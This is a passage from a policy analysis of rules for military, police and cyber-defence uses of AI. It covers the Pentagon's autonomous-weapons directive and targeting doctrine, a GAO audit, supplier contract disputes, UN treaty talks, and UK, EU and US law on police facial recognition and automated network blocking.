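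The memorandum also rescinded its Biden-era predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, along with "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes an October 2024 framework that prohibited certain uses of AI, including removing people from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 has a shorter list of prohibitions, which covers censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. It also ordered a separate policy for governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, either of which could restore some of the older limits.

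The department must now review the directive every year. The technology changes fast enough to justify this, and the 2012 text went more than ten years without a thorough revision. But a company may need several years to develop a weapon, and the rules it designed for could change before it finishes. Each review also gives officials a chance to remove safeguards they find inconvenient.

A small change of definition could matter more than new principles. People still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and a July article in Just Security argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them. The 2023 text counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. If the new text excluded weapons that an operator can override, a weapon that searched for targets far from any base would no longer need senior review, as long as someone was watching it over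 a data link.

### Targeting doctrine and "always in the loop"

The directive governs weapons, while a separate document, the joint targeting doctrine, describes how US forces decide what to fire at. Officials approved a revision of the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg described it in June in an article that NDTV carried.

A new chapter on the future describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions" and predicts a move to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. People would then supervise with a veto instead of approving each action. It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require US forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

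The same document warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and an appendix on past attempts at automation says that automation cannot replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use. The doctrine says AI in targeting needs unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg in reply that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This describes only present practice, and a press statement is not binding. The department could commit itself to human approval of every strike by adding that requirement to Directive 3000.09, which currently permits weapons that work without such approval. The phrase "critical operational decisions" is also ambiguous. An officer might regard the order to launch twenty drones as the critical decision, and each drone's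 choice of target as a detail of carrying it out.

Outsiders can hardly check how the doctrine has changed. The revised text is unclassified, but the department doesn't release it, so the public can read only the 2018 edition.

### Faster reviews for counter-drone weapons

Unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over US military bases, and in autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to approve counter-drone weapons faster. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's announcement.

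Lawyers now generally have 10 days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can grant interim or conditional approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. If an authority hasn't acted within 30 days, whoever made the request must notify the Secretary's office.

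Some of this is sensible, because the Air Force learns little by testing a jammer that the Army has already tested for the same purpose. Deciding what counts as a material change is harder. Suppose a maker retrains an interceptor's recognition software every month to keep up with new drones. The hardware stays the same, and someone under pressure could easily treat the new model as a routine update, even though the directive requires new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates.

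Hegseth then issued a corrected version dated 5 November. It directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). It also routes completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser to the department's General Counsel.

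Under the rule, if a reviewer wants three more weeks of tests, the delay is recorded as a risk. Neither the announcement nor Vincent's article mentions a similar record for a reviewer who approves a weapon too soon. That mistake would show up only later, perhaps when an interceptor came down on a road. The rule makes sense if unnecessary caution was the main problem, as Hegseth clearly believes, but it discourages useful objections as well as pointless ones.

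These ordinary reviews matter more for counter-drone weapons than for most others. A supervised gun that protects a manned base from drones fits the directive's main exemption, and a jammer probably fits another, so neither would need the senior review. The memorandum does not change the rules for using the weapons, so a base commander still needs the same legal authority to shoot down a drone over American soil, however quickly the weapon arrived.

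### What Congress has asked for

The laws on autonomous weapons described above require the department to inform Congress but do not limit what it may build. Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote on 21 September 2026 that they were increasingly concerned that agencies were putting the adoption of AI ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Reed has also called on Congress to set clearer limits for military AI. When Military Times reported this in October, the limits he called for had not become rules that an auditor could check.

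Congress may soon have more leverage. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters by October 2027. A new command of this kind needs a law, and senators could attach conditions to that law. But according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the officials setting up the command have written that if Congress doesn't legislate, the Secretary can delegate powers he already has.

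### What the Government Accountability Office found

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published an audit of how the Pentagon applies its own 2020 principles for AI. A 2021 memorandum turned the principles into six "tenets" of Responsible AI, which cover matters such as governance, testing and the workforce. In 2022 the department listed 64 pieces of work to put them into practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026.

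GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one selected project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Most reported taking at least first steps towards following the tenets, but some individual answers were less reassuring.

- Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).
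- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

The first answer is easy to misread, because a team that has identified risks has done part of its job, while the other four teams may have safer projects or may not have looked as hard. The third answer is more worrying. Adaptation, ageing data and a changing enemy can all make a system worse after its tests, and people would need monitoring to notice. "Don't know" could mean that a project was at an early stage, as some of the ten were, or that nobody had planned or paid for monitoring.

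The survey covered ten of 378 projects, under 3 per cent, and GAO selected them, so one can't conclude that 40 per cent of the Pentagon's projects ignore the tenets. Officials were also describing their own work, which probably makes the unfavourable answers more reliable than the favourable ones, since few people would exaggerate their own project's failings to an auditor. The published answers concern the tenets, so they don't show whether any weapon among the ten had passed the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

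The tenets are also weaker than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the audit, explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. A project manager who disregards them may therefore not be breaking any rule.

GAO's findings on the oversight office are independent of the survey. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were unfinished, almost four years after the department had listed them. In February, only three of the Responsible AI Division's ten posts were filled. If those three people had split the 378 projects equally, each would have had 126, with less than two working days a year for each project. Individual parts of the department are responsible for their own projects, so the division doesn't review every one. But it is supposed to give them guidance and expertise,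 which several respondents said they lacked.

A council in which the department's parts could discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities had prevented the division from organising meetings. Four of the ten parts said they had difficulties in that period that more collaboration could have eased. In August 2025 the department also moved the AI office down a level, so its chief now reports to the head of research instead of the Deputy Secretary.

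GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, and officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. In a January speech, Hegseth had said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The vacancies are consistent with that view, but they could also be the result of ordinary neglect.

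### Makers' contract terms

A company that supplies AI can restrict its use by contract. Anthropic, whose model Claude reportedly helped to generate targets in the Iran war, insisted that the model not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. According to GAO's summary, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

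According to PureSource News, a news aggregator, the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and cancelled all its federal contracts, and the company responded with two lawsuits. The site also reports that the government still let the National Security Agency use one of Anthropic's models under a waiver. The claim that all the contracts were cancelled may be exaggerated, or the cancellations may have been gradual, because Bloomberg's June article still described Anthropic as supplying the Pentagon's classified networks.

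NSPM-11 addresses such disputes by ordering agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or prevent its use. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

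The order is aimed at a company's ability to interfere. It might allow a contract clause that forbids a use, since the clause gives the company no technical means of stopping that use, but an official could also read the clause as an attempt to prevent it. A model trained by its maker to refuse certain requests is a harder case, because refusal prevents some uses, but the government may have known about it when it bought the model.

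The government has a good argument that a supplier in a dispute over terms shouldn't be able to switch off software that a crew relies on during an attack. Elected governments also have a better claim than company executives to decide how a country fights, because voters can't remove an executive.

One argument for Anthropic's position is that a model's maker may know more than its buyer about when the model fails. A contract can also hold the department to a limit it could otherwise remove by rewriting its own directive. And NSPM-11 bars only unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, so it doesn't answer the objection that some lawful surveillance, such as combining large amounts of commercially available data on Americans, may still go too far.

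Contract terms, however, are a weak means of oversight. A supplier usually can't read the logs of a classified network, so it may never learn that someone has broken the terms. It can refuse to renew the contract, but then the buyer can buy from a competitor with fewer conditions. NSPM-11 makes this easier by directing agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers.

### British practice

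Britain also relies on a flexible phrase. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The government has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any.

The British government has not adopted an official definition of fully autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee recommended one in December 2023, and the government declined. Royal Navy ships carry Phalanx, which in automatic mode meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The government's assurance about fully autonomous weapons must therefore use the term in a narrower sense, and without a definition nobody outside government can check whether a new weapon would break that assurance.

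Britain has had outside advice for longer than most countries. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the senior officers responsible for the subject, describes an ethics panel that has existed since 2021 and offers "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on principles, policies and frameworks. The panel includes critics, but members who object to a policy can't stop a purchase or a strike.

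### Two more years in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, and a formal group of experts took over the talks in 2017. The group completed a text in September 2026. In November, the convention's review conference in Geneva scheduled two more years of work on an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

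Supporters of a treaty generally favour a combination of bans and limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those designed to attack people. Others would remain legal, with limits on their targets, duration and area of use. Under such a treaty, a ship could keep its defensive gun, but an armed sentry post could not fire at people by itself. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", asked states to agree on binding rules by the end of 2026.

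The United States does not support a ban. In a 2018 paper, it argued that automatic target recognition can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. That is possible where the software is better than a tired soldier. The argument supports using good recognition software, but it doesn't show that a person should be unable to veto the result. The US has preferred voluntary commitments, such as its 2023 political declaration on military AI, which had 58 supporters by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

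Russia says existing humanitarian law is sufficient and a new treaty on autonomous weapons is unnecessary. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon they use. Treaty supporters reply that the law doesn't specify how much a person must know about a target before a machine attacks it. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on these weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, and five voted against it, including Russia and the United States.

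The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a binding text. Treaty supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere by majority, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get stricter rules but lose the participation of states building many of the weapons. Those earlier treaties have influenced some countries that never joined, but Russia, which joined neither, has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine.

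Compliance with limits on drones would be harder to check than compliance with limits on mines, which inspectors can count in a warehouse. Two drones may differ only in a setting that makes one wait for an operator's confirmation, and a soldier could change that setting minutes after an inspector left. A binding agreement limiting such drones would have to give outsiders access to records of their settings, which the US and Russia have so far had little reason to accept.

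## Rules for police surveillance and for automated cyber defence

Anyone can look up the threshold that London's police used on a given day, whereas a treaty inspector would struggle to learn how a soldier had set a drone. The legal dispute over police cameras is mainly about who may choose the threshold, the watchlist and the place, and who can overrule those choices. Much less law covers software that blocks network traffic or disconnects computers.

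### British police and their own policies

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, a consultation paper from Britain's Home Office, describes the legal basis as a "patchwork" of common law, data protection law and human rights law. According to the Home Office, as reported by Computer Weekly, a person who wanted to understand fully why the police may scan faces on her high street would have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and detailed documents from individual forces. The Home Office also complained that the patchwork doesn't give police the confidence to use the technology on a much larger scale, so it wants a new law partly so that they can use the cameras more.

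Until then, each force fills the gap with its own policy. The Met requires officers to create a watchlist less than 24 hours before a deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) lists the only three situations in which the Met's policy allows the cameras:

- at hotspots for crime or missing persons
- in protective security operations, for example at major events
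- where specific intelligence indicates that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place.

### The High Court ruling of April 2026

Shaun Thompson, the community worker whom police wrongly stopped near London Bridge in 2024, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, asked the High Court to declare this policy unlawful. According to the judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the software had matched Thompson with his brother, who was on bail and suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list but still made him prove who he was. Siblings often look alike, so relatives of people on a watchlist probably face more false alerts than other passers-by.

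Thompson and Carlo accepted that the police have the power to use facial recognition, but argued that the policy left officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a public authority may interfere with private life, free expression or assembly only under rules that people can find and whose effects they can foresee. Those rules, rather than the officials applying them, must set the limits of the power. A policy that let officers put cameras "wherever they may be useful" would presumably fail this test. One that allowed cameras only in the ten districts with the most robberies would probably pass, even if it was a bad idea.

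In Bridges (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force's rules lacked clear criteria for who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. The Met's policy has criteria for both. The claimants argued that these criteria exclude very little, and that in practice the Met could put cameras in virtually any busy part of London. In support, they offered a mathematical analysis by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London.

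The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because they considered them relevant to how far the cameras could reach, not to whether the policy was lawful. They noted that the policy does not use the number of passers-by as a criterion, and that some quiet areas qualify as crime hotspots while many busy ones do not. The policy also lets the Met use "operational experience" to identify hotspots. The claimants called this vague, but the judges took it to mean the evidence and experience of the whole force, not an officer's hunch. They unanimously dismissed the claim.

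The ruling settles only part of the dispute. A rule can be clear and still allow cameras in most of a city. The claimants did not raise proportionality, which is the question of whether the results justify so much scanning. They also brought no claim under the duty of public bodies to consider equality, so the judges did not have to decide whether the Met had done enough about racial bias. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, criticises the narrow challenge for leaving significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported on the day of the judgment that an appeal was planned.

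The case may have changed the policy before it reached a hearing. Thompson and Carlo first sued over an older version. Shortly afterwards, in June 2024, the Met accepted that parts of it were unclear and could make it seem more permissive than intended. It published the present version that September and later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. The lawsuit can't fully explain the change, because the Met had already decided in March to review the policy. The Met replaced the policy without asking Parliament and could do so again, but the judges ruled only on the September 2024 version.

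### What the regulators found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, completed five audits of police facial recognition between 2025 and August 2026. Its *Facial recognition in policing* reports that forces generally had a documented legal basis and did not use more data than they needed in live deployments. It also found poor record keeping, unclear senior responsibility and too little checking for accuracy and bias. The auditors made 107 recommendations. The forces accepted 93 fully and 14 partly, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

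These audits found weaker controls on retrospective searches, in which police compare a picture with images they already hold, than on live cameras. Greater Manchester Police, for instance, had no policy for searching the Police National Database. Public debate is mostly about the live cameras, which are more visible because they are used from vans in the street.

The ICO's later audit of the Met found the same pattern. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports 18 recommendations on retrospective searches, three of them urgent, and 11 non-urgent ones on live use. The ICO rated both uses "reasonable", but the Met did not refresh its staff's training in live facial recognition or officially record who had completed it. British police rely on a trained officer to catch false alerts, so a force should at least be able to show that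 this officer has had the training.

An auditor also depends on what the police and the government tell it. The ICO said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of bias in the algorithm used to search the national database. It called this disappointing because it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies about their use of data. The laboratory found the bias by testing the software, and an audit of training records and policies would not have revealed it.

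The ICO audited the first five forces with their consent, but it also has the power to compel forces. In August 2026 it issued an enforcement notice to the Met over other data protection failures. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, doubts that existing duties are enough unless someone presses forces to meet them. In *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, he observes that many of the ICO's recommendations repeat what the law already requires. One of the audited forces still kept custody photographs of people without a conviction or charge for longer than it should. Just over 14 years earlier, a High Court judge had told the Met to revise its policy on such pictures within "months rather than years". The audited force was not the Met, but the example suggests that a court ruling against one force can take a very long time to change what others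 do.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, told the government in February 2026 that a new law must include "a meaningful regulatory regime". His office promotes a code of practice for surveillance cameras but cannot order a police force to switch them off. He has watched recent deployments and seen that practice differs between forces, as one would expect if each writes its own policy.

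### The law Britain has promised

The government consulted the public from December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and planned to respond within 12 weeks, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). Twelve weeks from the closing date was 7 May. The government responded on 4 November, almost six months late.

In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises a specific law, a legal code of practice, independent tests for bias and a new watchdog. If a force failed to comply, the watchdog could, in extreme cases, take enforcement action that might lead to a court injunction against using the technology, but it apparently could not order the force to stop on its own authority.

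Under the proposals, police could use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area. With nearly 18,000 names on a list, almost any busy street in London would meet that condition. According to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, a coalition of 12 campaign groups instead wants police to justify in detail why a particular person on the watchlist will be at the location, and to show that they have tried every other way of finding that person. A judge or an independent authority would have to approve each deployment. The groups would allow the cameras only for threats to life, serious crimes and searches for missing people or victims of kidnapping or trafficking.

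That would rule out much of what British police now do with the cameras. The Home Office reports that police used them at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026 to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven for breaking their conditions. Supporters of the present practice would count all 86 checks as useful supervision, but under the campaigners' rules officers probably could not have scanned a carnival crowd to make them.

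Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached", and wants the government to halt the expansion until the safeguards exist. The government is instead paying to triple the number of vans, and the Met plans to start using its new fixed cameras in central London before the end of 2026. The new rules are to go in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet laid before Parliament when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) appeared on 17 November. Webster welcomed the plan but asked how it would define necessity and proportionality, what would go into the law and what into the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. A code is easier than an Act to update when the technology changes, but it is usually also easier for ministers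 to weaken.

### The European Union's limits

*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) contrasts British practice with the EU's AI Act, which largely prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places. The prohibition has applied since February 2025 and covers "real-time remote biometric identification", which means identifying people at a distance as they pass. Police may still use it to search for particular missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

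Even then, a member state must first pass a national law that permits such use. A judge or an independent authority must authorise it beforehand. In an emergency, police can start at once, but they must apply for authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They must also notify the data protection authority and the market regulator each time they use a system.

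A British watchlist that includes people only so that officers can check whether they are complying with court orders would not fit these exceptions. The terrorism exception is less clear, because the threat can be "foreseeable" as well as present, and a cautious police chief could foresee a threat at many large public events. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". They are still stricter than the British rules because they require outside authorisation, whereas in Britain a police officer authorises the deployment. The French software that detects crowds and abandoned bags falls outside the prohibition because it doesn't identify anyone.

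Another rule in the Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This would help most if the second person looked at the pictures before hearing what the first had decided. National law can waive the requirement for police and border work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The ban and its exceptions are already in force, but the EU has postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, including this one, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

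The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence agency and a police force bought the same face recognition program, the Act would cover the police's use of it to find a robber but not the agency's use of it to find a spy. If the agency then lent its system to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act would apply, because the system would no longer be used exclusively for national security.

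### Federal agencies in the United States

The US has no comparable national law on police facial recognition. Federal agencies follow a memorandum, M-25-21, that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight suited to the use and give people a way to contest a decision. The memorandum presumes that identifying people by their faces in public places is high-impact.

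Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to adopt these practices or stop using the systems. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive a practice if it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct important work, but must report the waiver, and the agency must publish a summary. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems or bind city police. Neither the New Orleans police who received face alerts on their phones nor a sheriff who searched a number-plate network for private reasons would have broken it.

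Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI. For more than 200 uses that could affect people's rights or safety, the 2024 inventories, made under similar earlier rules, mainly showed that agencies had received extensions of up to a year. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory lists Mobile Fortify, an app with which immigration officers photograph people's faces to identify them, as high-impact and already deployed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the two agencies using it, had not yet completed its impact assessment. The deadline was still some months away, so this was not necessarily a breach, but an assessment completed after deployment can't influence the decision to start using the app.

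The agencies fill in these inventories themselves. An agency can report that human oversight exists, but the entry doesn't include how often officers rejected a match. An inspector general or the Government Accountability Office would have to check that separately.

### Why little law governs an automatic block

A company normally needs no permit to install software that blocks traffic or disconnects the company's own computers, and no judge or regulator approves the threshold at which the software acts. This is mostly because the company has consented, the action stays inside its network, and someone can usually undo it. Laws against hacking reflect the same reasoning and generally forbid access to a computer without the owner's permission, so the software may isolate an infected company laptop but may not break into the attacker's machine.

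These are good reasons for an ordinary office, but less convincing where the software could wrongly disconnect part of a hospital or a power plant.

Consent to automated cyber defence comes from whoever signed the contract. A hospital's IT department can accept the risk of a wrong block, but the patient whose scan is late had no say and probably doesn't know that the software exists. Patients don't approve the hospital's generators or lifts either, but detailed safety rules usually govern those, and an inspector can ask to see the test records.

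When the software disconnects a hospital's machines, it can affect people outside the hospital, even though the action technically stays inside the network. Family doctors may be waiting for results from the hospital's laboratory, and ambulances may have to go elsewhere if its admissions system is down. A power plant is connected even more closely to its surroundings. If the software blocked the link through which a control centre adjusts the plant's output, operators might have to run the plant by hand or shut it down, and other plants would have to make up the difference at once.

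Whether an action can be undone depends on what happens while it is in effect. An analyst may need two minutes to reconnect a hospital computer, but that won't undo any harm to a patient whose doctors couldn't see her drug allergies for an hour. A large steam plant that has shut down can take many hours to return to full output, even if the software reconnects its computers immediately.

How often this would happen can be estimated roughly. Suppose that software isolates 50 of a hospital's computers in a year, and that 99 per cent of its decisions are correct, the standard Microsoft sets for its automatic containment. The hospital could then expect

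50 × 0.01 = 0.5 wrong isolations a year,

or one every two years. Most would hit an office computer and hardly matter. The hospital can exempt the few machines on which lives depend, but an intruder who reached one of those would then meet no automatic resistance. Requiring approval for every block would be worse still, since ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until they pay, can disable a whole hospital overnight. A sensible rule for such places would probably require them to list the critical machines, decide beforehand what the software may do to each, and practise working without them.

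Some existing law applies after the harm. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, large hospitals and energy companies must warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. The directive defines an incident by its effect, such as the loss of a service, so an automated block that stopped a hospital's admissions could count even without an attacker. The authorities would not hear about smaller mistakes that might have alerted them to the problem earlier. A patient could also sue the hospital, but she would need evidence about why the software acted, and the vendor would hold some of it.

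The AI Act leaves another gap, for cybersecurity software. It treats AI safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or water as high-risk, but its introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Security software able to disconnect a power plant's equipment would therefore not fall under the strict duties that could apply to software that helps keep the equipment within safe limits.

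### Guidance for security agents, and the military exclusion

In 2026 cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain and partner countries issued joint guidance on adopting AI agents based on language models. They advised organisations to start with low-risk tasks, give an agent only the access it needs and keep people in charge of consequential actions.

The guidance is advice, so a company does not break the law by ignoring it. It could still have some force, since a court or an insurer might ask after an accident why a hospital had given an agent more access than the government recommended. In its cyber strategy, the US government pledges to promote the use of such agents in defending networks. The two documents are compatible if agencies promote agents with narrow permissions. They would conflict if officials measured success by the number of agents in use or the speed of their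 responses, because human approval makes both figures look worse.

Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomy in weapons, excludes cyberspace capabilities. This makes sense for a filter that drops hostile traffic, since senior officials can't review every filter. But the exclusion also covers offensive programs. A program that chose and disabled computers in an enemy's power grid would not need the directive's senior review, although it could put a hospital out of action just as bombing a substation could. Other orders govern military cyber operations, but many of them are secret, so the public can't tell whether anyone has to approve letting such a program choose its own targets.

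### Who authorises, who learns of it and who can stop it

| | Live facial recognition in London | Live facial recognition in the EU | High-impact AI in US federal agencies | Automatic blocking in a company's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises in advance | A senior police officer, under the Met's policy | A judge or independent authority, if national law permits the use | The agency | The customer, often with thresholds the vendor chose |
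| Who must be told | The public, by signs at the site | The data protection authority and market regulator | The White House budget office, and the public through inventories | Usually nobody; in the EU, the authorities after a serious failure of an essential service |
| Who can audit | The ICO | The authorities notified | Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office | The customer, as far as the vendor's records allow |
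| Who can order a stop | The Met, the ICO or a court | The authorising body or a court | The agency's leadership or a court | The customer |

People affected by a mistake also differ in what they can find out. Thompson knew that a camera had picked him out, because officers stopped him next to the van, and he could take the Met to court. When a filter blocks someone's web request, they may see only an error page and not know whether a rule, a fault or their own connection caused it.

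Operators can also stop a system faster than regulators or courts can. Essex Police had paused its cameras before the ICO audited the force, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), and it did not need an injunction to do so. A hospital's administrator can exempt a wrongly isolated computer within minutes. But the operator has to notice the problem and want to act on it. Essex noticed only after researchers had walked volunteers past its cameras, and no rule described here requires a hospital to allow a similar test of its security software.
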